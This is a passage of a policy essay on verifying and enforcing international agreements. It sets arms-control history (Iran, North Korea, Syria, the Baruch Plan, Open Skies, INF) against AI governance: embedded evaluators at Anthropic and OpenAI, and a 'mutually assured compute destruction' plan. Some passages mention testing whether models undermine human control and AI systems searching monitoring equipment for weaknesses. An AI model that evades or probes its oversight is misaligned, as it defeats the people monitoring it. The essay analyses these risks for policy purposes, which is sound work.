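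A compromise would be to publish evidence about a model's behaviour immediately but delay publishing methods that sharply reduce the computing power a model needs, much as biologists have withheld dangerous details. Companies already claim to make a similar distinction, and outsiders have started to find out how much evidence the companies withhold that should be published.

### What companies and the United States would lose

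Total research transparency would destroy most of the value of the leading companies' research secrets. Companies that were behind, including those in other countries, would catch up for free. The AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit because one company or government would find it harder to control all the most capable AI. It expects the leading companies and large parts of the US executive branch to oppose the plan for the same reason.

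The United States would also give up much of its lead over China. Its other main advantage is having more chips, and Plan A would restrict competition over those too. An American government would have to believe that the danger of racing was worse than losing both advantages. A Chinese government that was behind would find the same terms much easier to accept.

Publication could also discourage useful research. A company that tests whether its model lies to users may get an embarrassing result, which it could not hide under total transparency, so it might prefer safety research that was certain to look good. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this drawback and notes that filtered transparency would reduce it, because fewer people would see the results. Under total transparency, outsiders could buy computing time and run some of the tests a company had avoided, but they would need money and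 would have to think of the right tests.

### METR's experience as an outsider

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, assesses the risks of advanced AI models. For its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, it asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the danger of losing control of their systems. METR had to plan its argument in advance, then write questions that were obviously relevant to that danger. For example, it could ask whether the companies' models reasoned in neuralese, and all four said they did not use such designs. But METR could not ask for a detailed description of their training process, which might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of.

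The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. Each company could also redact what it had shared. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the information behind the report. When the group could finally talk to other researchers, those conversations quickly raised considerations the group had missed. In an earlier exercise, one METR employee worked inside a company for three weeks and could not tell his manager how it was going.

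This account comes from a METR researcher who supports total transparency, so it is not neutral. But it describes a practical drawback of confidentiality that people debating leaks tend to overlook. Researchers who are not allowed to talk to their colleagues make more mistakes, even when they and the company are honest.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that later that month six companies signed a voluntary White House pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

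According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, negotiations were difficult because both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of its models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object publicly to redactions without revealing what the company removed.

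Anthropic withholds model designs from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's material. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a government, and the bank doesn't choose them.

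Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, needs approval to publish its review. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at an AI company should do this job.

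A separate METR study of Anthropic, which began before the September pledge, shows what deeper access can add. METR spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

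The researchers could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it believed privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

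The public still could not check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give others a roadmap for going faster.

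McCandlish's argument against publishing algorithms may well be right, but withholding them also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions safety alone would justify. A second evaluator with the same access and no ties to the company could at least check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. It named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six Apollo Research employees will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control, under terms set out in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes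 a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand and fix their models.

Even with this access, the evaluators see less than an employee can. They have no access to Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

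Apollo is also not allowed to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, describes these terms. It welcomes the pilots but points out that none of them includes a check on whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Such a check would be the closest equivalent to verification in arms control, and it would probably require access to the private conversations and internal messages that OpenAI has withheld.

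Employees may also be wary of talking. Weeks before it announced the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three members of staff for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an evaluator who depends on employees for leads will learn less if those employees think talking could get them fired.

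The arrangements at both companies most closely resemble filtered transparency, but private organisations do the auditing instead of American and Chinese government auditors. The companies entered into them voluntarily and could presumably decline to renew them after an unwelcome report.

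## After a violation is found: the enforcement gap

In *After Detection—What?* (January 1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé complained that governments were putting great effort into detecting violations of future arms control agreements and much less into deciding how to respond. He argued that a government would risk even very probable discovery if it thought it could discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction. Universal inspection would make discovery more likely and open publication would make it harder to keep a discovery secret, but neither would oblige anyone to act.

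In a study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé considered four things a violator might fear: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that went further. He expected world opinion to have little effect. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his remark that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short". Iklé also thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might avoid a quarrel that would spoil its other plans.

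### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a government gains b if it cheats undetected and loses c if inspectors catch it. If p is the probability of detection, cheating is worth (1 − p)b − pc on average. This is negative, and detection therefore deters, when

p > b / (b + c)

If a state gains 10 from undetected cheating and loses 90 when caught, any detection probability above 10% is enough to deter it. If the loss is only 5, inspectors must catch more than two-thirds of violations. If the loss is zero, no detection probability is high enough, because the state has nothing to lose by trying.

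The last case is why Iklé worried about merely restoring the military balance. If the injured country builds only the weapons it would have had without the agreement, a cheat that cares only about the balance ends up no worse off. Iklé described its attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the earlier model of temptation, the outcome was a little more hopeful because the cheat also lost the benefits of mutual restraint. Iklé wanted the injured country to do more than restore the balance, by spending more on defence and accepting the risk of a faster arms race.

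The formula also holds only if punishment always follows detection. If other governments punish an exposed cheat with probability r, and the cheat otherwise keeps its gain, deterrence requires p × r > b / (b + c). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, the product must still exceed 10%. Inspectors who catch 90% of cheats will not deter this government if only one exposed cheat in ten is punished, because the product is 9%. Perfect inspectors would raise it to 10%, which still isn't enough. With the original inspectors, punishing two exposed cheats in ten would raise it to 18%.

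### The response has to arrive in time

A response must also arrive before the violator finishes:

detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) set deadlines for several of these stages. It limited Iran's uranium stocks and capped enrichment at 3.67%, so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal.

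Inspectors could visit Iran's declared enrichment plants every day. If the IAEA suspected work elsewhere and Iran could not explain it, the two had 14 days to agree on access. A commission of the six powers, Iran and the European Union then had seven days to decide the matter by at least five of its eight votes, so the Americans and Europeans could outvote the others. Iran had three more days to comply, for a total of 24. Critics said this gave Iran time to remove evidence. The objection was weak for a uranium plant, where stray particles are very hard to remove, but stronger for a workshop testing electronics.

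The parties had up to 35 days to settle a complaint. If they failed, any of the six powers could take it to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Here is how a serious violation might have unfolded, assuming that the first tip takes 90 days, laboratory work takes 30 and sanctions need six months to change Iran's mind.

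| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Iran starts enriching uranium at a hidden plant |
| 90 | An informant leads the IAEA to the building |
| 114 | Inspectors get in after the longest permitted delay |
| 144 | A laboratory finds particles of highly enriched uranium |
| 179 | The complaint procedure ends without a settlement |
| 209 | UN sanctions return |
| 389 | The economic damage persuades Iran to stop |

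Iran would have had enough weapons-grade uranium on day 365, more than three weeks before the end of the timeline. It would still have had to make the bomb, but that work is easier to hide. A universal right of entry that cut the 24-day delay to one day would move the end of the timeline up to day 366. Most of the time is spent finding the plant and waiting for sanctions to work, so governments in this position would probably threaten force as soon as they had the laboratory results.

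### North Korea had fourteen years

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let the IAEA verify its nuclear material until 1992. It declared it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The agency's samples showed it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two places where it seemed to be hiding nuclear waste.

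In February 1993 the agency demanded access to both places. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency reported the country to the Security Council, which only called on it to reconsider, and China abstained even from that vote.

The inspectors had found the discrepancy within months, but other governments had no good response. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and China opposed sanctions. The Clinton administration considered bombing the main nuclear site in 1994, then negotiated an agreement that froze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions played an important part in North Korea's decision. The agreement put off the disputed inspections for years, and nobody resolved the discrepancy of 1992.

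The freeze kept the plutonium plants shut for eight years but collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of the test, and North Korea has carried out five more tests since.

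Roberts feared in 2001 that failure in both North Korea and Iraq would convince other states that arms control was powerless. No other country is known to have built its first nuclear weapon since 2006. Most had other reasons not to build one, including American protection, but a treaty can evidently survive one inadequately punished violation.

### Syria gave up weapons under threat

In August 2013 Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into suburbs of Damascus, killing hundreds of people. Residents posted videos within hours. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, though it had long been bound by an older ban on using such weapons. President Obama had said that using chemical weapons would cross a red line, and he prepared to bomb Syria.

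Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of the declared stock left the country in June 2014. The videos helped make the attack impossible to ignore, but reports of smaller attacks earlier that year had changed nothing. The threat of American bombing had raised c in the formula.

The penalty for violations soon weakened again. Syrian forces used chlorine from 2014, and in April 2017 they killed more than 80 people with sarin in Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at one air base, which was back in use within days. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government that October, and in November Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after the attack near Damascus.

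Inspectors began to get full answers only after Syria's government fell in December 2024. This fits Roberts' finding that outsiders have seldom restored compliance without regime change. But the chemicals removed from Syria in 2014 could have killed a great many people, so even a partial response was worthwhile.

### Iran and the loss of the inspectors

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits. This weakened deterrence in a way the formula doesn't show. A penalty deters cheating only if a government can avoid it by complying, and Iran lost most of its foreign trade even though it had complied.

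Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60% and had stopped applying the Additional Protocol. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that on the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June. Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the visit did not take place. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July.

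Britain, France and Germany then used the deal's automatic procedure to restore UN sanctions, which returned at the end of September 2025. By November, inspectors were back at several undamaged sites, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that, as of that November, IAEA inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but none of the other facilities, and the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

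Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% was last estimated at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%, so a few hundred good centrifuges could probably enrich enough of the stock to 90% for one bomb within weeks. The agency does not know where the stock is now. It has never inspected the new Isfahan plant and does not know its exact location. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is a failure of verification, not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

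The bombing destroyed centrifuges and probably delayed any Iranian bomb. It also ended most of the inspections that could have shown how long the delay was. A government that responds with force can act within days, which satisfies the timing condition, but it can bomb only the sites it knows about, and it may know about fewer sites afterwards if inspections end.

### Violators with a veto

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that Russia and China voted against discussing the matter. They lost by 11 votes to two and could not block the discussion, because a veto does not apply to the agenda. A veto does apply to new sanctions and military action, so any of the five permanent members can protect itself or an ally from them.

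The Iran deal's sanctions were designed to return automatically unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. In September 2025, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep them lifted, and the sanctions returned despite objections from Russia and China.

Russia and China then said that the sanctions had no legal force, and China remained the main buyer of Iranian oil. Automatic sanctions can establish a legal obligation, but they can't make a great power comply with it. Governments can also dispute who has the right to trigger the sanctions. When the United States tried in 2020, nearly every other Security Council member said it had lost that right by leaving the nuclear deal.

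The permanent members accepted this procedure for Iran, but would be much less likely to accept it for themselves. In 2021, for example, 45 countries formally asked Russia to explain the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied with questions, and the matter went no further. An agreement could instead require every member to raise tariffs on any country the inspectorate finds in violation. But imposing tariffs on the United States or China would hurt smaller countries badly, and both powers would put great pressure on the inspectors before they reported.

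### States that refuse entry or stay outside

An agreement could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as proof of guilt, but a refusal is weaker evidence when honest states might also refuse. Suppose other governments think there is a 30% chance that a state is cheating. If 90% of cheating states and only 10% of honest ones would refuse an inspection, a refusal raises that chance to 79%. If half of honest states would also refuse, because they have other secrets or fear an attack, it rises only to 44%. Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had no banned weapons left to hide, and its case shows how damaging it can be to mistake obstruction for proof of guilt.

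Punishing refusal as an offence in itself would be safer, because it requires no claim to know what is in the building. The penalty could increase each week until inspectors got in. But a state with a bomb programme would readily accept a small penalty, and a large one would push an honest state to reveal real military secrets. Iran would also object that its enemies bombed the sites it had declared. The inspectors did not cause the bombing, but a government in that position has an obvious reason to keep the location of its remaining uranium secret.

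States can also leave a treaty or refuse to join it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw after three months' notice, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. One remedy is to make membership more attractive. Roberts notes, for example, that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not sell certain useful chemicals to countries outside it. In 2009 the Security Council also affirmed that a country that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. This is sensible, but North Korea had already shown little concern about being held responsible.

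The remaining option is force, which raises the question of why a state should obey an agreement it never signed. The effects of force may also be short-lived. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into the secret programme that inspectors failed to find.

### Evidence that governments can dispute

Even the best monitoring leaves some findings open to argument. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, explain that a central office sends the treaty's members the measurements, and each government judges compliance for itself. To have a 90% chance of evading the treaty's seismic network, a state would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of about 100 tonnes of conventional explosive.

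A small experiment might exceed the limit by accident, and nobody might know who caused an explosion in international waters. A government might have good evidence from a spy satellite but be unable to show it without revealing how the satellite worked.

Once the treaty is in force, an accused state will have 48 hours to answer a direct question from another member. If the question goes through the Executive Council, the answer must reach the questioner within 96 hours. These deadlines are short, but a state can meet them with an evasive reply. A dissatisfied accuser can then ask again, call a special meeting or seek an inspection.

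Chalmers and Wingo conclude that governments find it easier to build confidence in private than to resolve concerns in public. This is a good argument against publishing every suspicion immediately, since a government that has made an honest mistake is less likely to admit it after being publicly accused of cheating. The inspectorate could give the accused government 48 hours to respond in private, then publish both the evidence and the response. That would be too short for most cover-ups, although a biological laboratory could destroy a lot of evidence in two days.

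Publication would help more with distrust of the accuser. Roberts describes how American allies came to distrust Washington's accusations, partly because of its unconvincing claims about toxins in South-East Asia and its 1998 bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan. If anyone could examine the evidence, a government would need less trust in the accuser. But some governments could still argue about published evidence, since Roberts adds that they find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to help punish the violator.

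### Enforcers who lose interest

German troops marched into the Rhineland in March 1936, although two treaties required Germany to keep the area free of troops. Hudson Institute's *Sanctions on Iran Won't Be Cranked Back Up* recalls that no other party took enforcement action. Britain and France could see the violation without inspectors, but they did not want to risk a war over it.

Governments are less willing to enforce rules against distant violators. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members in Iraq's. Enforcers also tire of sanctions that reduce their trade for years and produce no visible result. In March 2024, more than 17 years after North Korea's first nuclear test, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported on how North Korea evaded UN sanctions. The United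 States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a replacement, which can publish its findings but lacks the Security Council's authority.

Sanctions can be written to stay in force until somebody votes to end them, but customs officers can still stop checking cargo. The AI Futures Project's Plan A for the United States and China is instead designed to achieve its goals before enforcers lose patience. Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that the Iran deal barely lasted two years, and argues that the two countries should aim to get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two. That would help only if researchers could make advanced AI safe in that time.

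### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A would deter cheating by letting each country destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put almost all its data centres in a place such as Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in a place such as Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received coded messages from the rival country. If either country caught the other secretly racing towards superintelligence, it could stop sending the messages and bomb the other's data centres. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

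The fullest critique is Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, computing power increases about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Enforcers would have to detect the violation, decide what to do and respond within that time.

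Detection is the easiest part to speed up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a company audited once a month would have a month to cheat between visits. Under total research transparency, the public and rival companies could read the logs as they appeared. However, Forethought points out that a violator with millions of expert AI systems could use them to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment.

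The violating country could also disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres, which may be possible with two countries. If Europe caught up, someone would need to be able to destroy its data centres too. If only China could reach them, the United States would have to rely on China to stop a European breach.

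Forethought worries most that a government would decide not to retaliate. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking first under nuclear deterrence would here stop it from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy its data centres in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, the victim would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, and would lose its own. By then these might make up most of the economy. In Plan A's figures for 2040, China has a bit more than half as much computing power as the United States. If both sides destroyed everything within reach, only older chips in storage would remain, and China would have a tenth as much as the United States. Retaliating would therefore ruin China's economy and leave it further behind.

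Kokotajlo agrees that destroying each other's computers would do governments enormous harm. He says it should, because otherwise they would do it over a tariff. He expects them to do it only to prevent something they fear even more. He also describes a case in which this safeguard would fail. Under a new president who strongly favours AI, some American companies say they see a safe path to superintelligence and start pursuing it. Other governments are only half convinced, but they do nothing and hope for the best. He would still prefer that to the present situation, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks.

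A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it contains almost no procedure for settling disputes before the bombing starts. A government can detect incoming missiles by radar, but the warning of a dangerous AI project would come from experts who often disagree. The critic adds that a country whose economy depended less on chips might start the destruction on purpose to get ahead. A member of the group replied that the group would welcome a better procedure, and that even the rough version is better than no agreement.

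The incentive not to retaliate seems the more serious weakness, because governments could agree on a procedure but probably can't remove the incentive. Governments would be willing to use smaller penalties. They might switch off a tenth of the violator's chips for a month and go further only if the violation continued. But smaller steps take time, and by 2040 the plan might leave governments only hours to respond.

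Forethought also suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the bombing without human approval. This would make the threat believable, but a monitoring fault could then destroy much of the world economy, and the monitoring systems described earlier might produce thousands of unexplained mismatches a year. Forethought's other idea is better. Governments would limit the number of chips but let software improve slowly, so that a broken agreement would not lead to such a fast explosion in AI capabilities. Kokotajlo calls this very reasonable but prefers Plan A, partly because governments can destroy chips but cannot make people forget an algorithm.

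### Has publicity alone ever stopped a violation?

The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk may be the most encouraging case. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021) examines it alongside Germany's rearmament after the First World War, Iraq and North Korea. The Soviet Union was the only one of the four violators to back down permanently without a war. The American government publicised the radar for years and said in 1988 that it would sign no new agreement on strategic weapons while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle it and admitted that it broke the treaty. Publicity made the radar embarrassing, but Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted the new agreement.

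In August 1977 a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and the news soon became public. Several Western governments warned South Africa, and it abandoned the test. It then secretly built six bombs, work that a satellite could not see.

Iran is a stronger example, at least for a while. An opposition group publicly revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Iran suspended enrichment in late 2003, and American intelligence agencies later concluded that it had also halted work on weapon design that autumn because of international scrutiny and pressure. By then, however, American troops had invaded neighboring Iraq, and European governments were offering Iran a deal. Iran resumed enrichment in 2006.

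Taiwan stopped its secret nuclear weapons work, at first without publicity. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist and CIA informant, fled to the United States in January 1988 with evidence of the work. American officials privately demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor involved, and it quickly did. Taiwan depended on American protection against China and could not risk refusing. Vanunu's photographs of Dimona had appeared on the front page of a British newspaper 15 months earlier, but the United States made no such demand of Israel.

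## Why governments refuse openness, and when they have accepted it

Inspectors can expose violations only in countries that let them in. For forty years the Soviet Union refused almost every proposal for foreign inspection on its territory, then between 1986 and 1989 it opened army exercises, missile bases and a nuclear test site. The refusals made more sense than American officials usually admitted, and the reversal depended on conditions, most of which don't exist between the United States and China today.

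### An uneven bargain

As Bohr admitted, openness demands more of a closed country than of an open one. Suppose outsiders already know 80% of what inspectors would find in an open country, but only 20% of what they would find in a closed one. If the two countries admit each other's inspectors, the closed one reveals the remaining 80% about itself and learns only the remaining 20% about the open one.

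These percentages are crude because some secrets matter far more than others, but Soviet leaders faced roughly this choice. In the 1950s a Soviet diplomat in the United States could buy good maps, aerial photographs and industrial statistics, while an American in Moscow could not trust the maps. The chief Soviet cartographer admitted in 1988 that Soviet mapmakers had been falsifying them for about fifty years.

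Governments also keep secrets from their own citizens. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the plutonium plant near Ozersk. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 10,000 people but did not admit the accident until 1989. The CIA had heard of it by about 1960 and also kept quiet. Inspectors who were free to publish would have told both Soviet citizens and the Pentagon. A rival can offer to cut its own weapons in return for military secrets, but it has little to offer a government that keeps secrets because it fears its own citizens.

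### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 American advisers led by Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, published a plan for international control of atomic energy. The Acheson–Lilienthal report concluded that inspection alone would not work. If every country ran its own reactors and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess what each government intended to do with the products, and few able scientists would want to spend their careers on such police work.

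The advisers therefore proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Anyone else who built an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge motives. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would not get far ahead of the others.

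Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, made it tougher. Violators would face certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first sign a ban and destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the ban taking effect. They would discuss detailed controls separately, and the veto would remain.

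Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to let foreigners survey its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its whole arsenal, then about nine bombs, with no inspectors to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946. Five days later the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

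In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered regular inspections of declared plants and special inspections of suspected violations. Western governments rejected the offer as too weak, although it resembled the system the IAEA later adopted.

The veto probably mattered less than the argument about it suggests. Acheson thought Baruch's provisions on punishment added nothing, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules. Dropping the provisions would have removed one Soviet objection, but Stalin was very unlikely to accept any plan that stopped his bomb programme.

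The United States also wanted secrecy. It tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July 1946, in the middle of the talks, and a month later Congress passed a law that cut off atomic information even to Britain, its wartime partner. In 1948 Niels Bohr urged the Truman administration to make an offer of openness, but it never did. His open letter appeared about two weeks before the Korean War began and had little effect.

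### Eisenhower's Open Skies offer

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete plans of their military establishments and photograph each other's territory from the air. (The 1992 Open Skies Treaty took its name from this offer.) The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, seemed interested. Nikita Khrushchev, who held the real power, told Eisenhower the same day that it was a scheme for spying.

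Khrushchev had reason to object, because the offer did not limit weapons and the Soviet Union would have revealed its military targets in return for photographs of a country it already knew fairly well. According to his son Sergei, Khrushchev also feared that the pictures would show how weak Soviet forces were. The American U-2 spy plane made its first test flight about two weeks after the summit and was flying over the Soviet Union without permission within a year. Eisenhower later told an interviewer that he had known the Soviets would refuse.

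Soviet negotiators preferred to station foreign observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where they could notice preparations for a surprise attack without touring the rest of the country. Eisenhower was willing to accept these posts in addition to the flights. In November 1956 the Soviet government said it would consider flights over a strip of Europe 800 kilometres deep on each side of the line between the two alliances, but the two governments never agreed on the area.

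In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on paper to almost unlimited inspection. Under the text, which is in the United Nations' *Existing principles and proposals for the conduct of disarmament negotiations* (1977), countries would disarm in verified stages, nobody would gain a military advantage at any stage, and inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places" as necessary for verification.

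The two sides could not agree on whether to let inspectors count the weapons a country kept. The Americans insisted on it, because watching a country destroy 100 bombers proves little if nobody knows whether it has 200 or 2,000 left. The Soviets said counting the remaining weapons would be espionage.

An American draft treaty of April 1962 proposed a compromise. Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare the weapons in each, and inspectors would gain access to a few more zones at every stage. If they picked three zones out of ten at random, a government hiding weapons in one zone would have a 30% chance of being caught, and the other seven zones would stay closed. The Soviet Union did not accept this either.

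### What Moscow opened in 1986–89

The first breakthrough concerned army exercises, which could be cover for an invasion. In the Stockholm accord of September 1986, 35 countries agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A country with doubts could demand an inspection, and the host could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. The host had to let up to four inspectors into the area within 36 hours of the request and allow them to inspect for 48 hours from the ground, the air or both. In August 1987 American officers used the new right to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

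The accord covered Europe as far as the Ural Mountains, so it opened the western Soviet Union but no territory in the United States. Moscow accepted it even though the terms were unequal both as written and in practice.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Inspectors counted and measured the missiles, watched crews destroy them and returned at short notice to the bases that had held them.

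The banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked much like the permitted SS-25 inside its canister. Because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming through the canister, without seeing a warhead.

Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, promoted a series of less formal visits. His American colleague Frank von Hippel recalls in the University of Copenhagen abstracts that Velikhov suggested the first visit to him in October 1985, at an earlier Copenhagen conference on Bohr's open world. In July 1986, seismologists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, began installing instruments about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

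The Soviet Union had stopped testing at the time, so the American seismologists measured background vibration and earthquakes. When it resumed testing in February 1987, Soviet officials made them switch off the instruments during tests. In September 1987 the seismologists recorded chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes. The ground was quiet and carried high-frequency waves well, which suggested that nearby instruments could detect very small nuclear tests.

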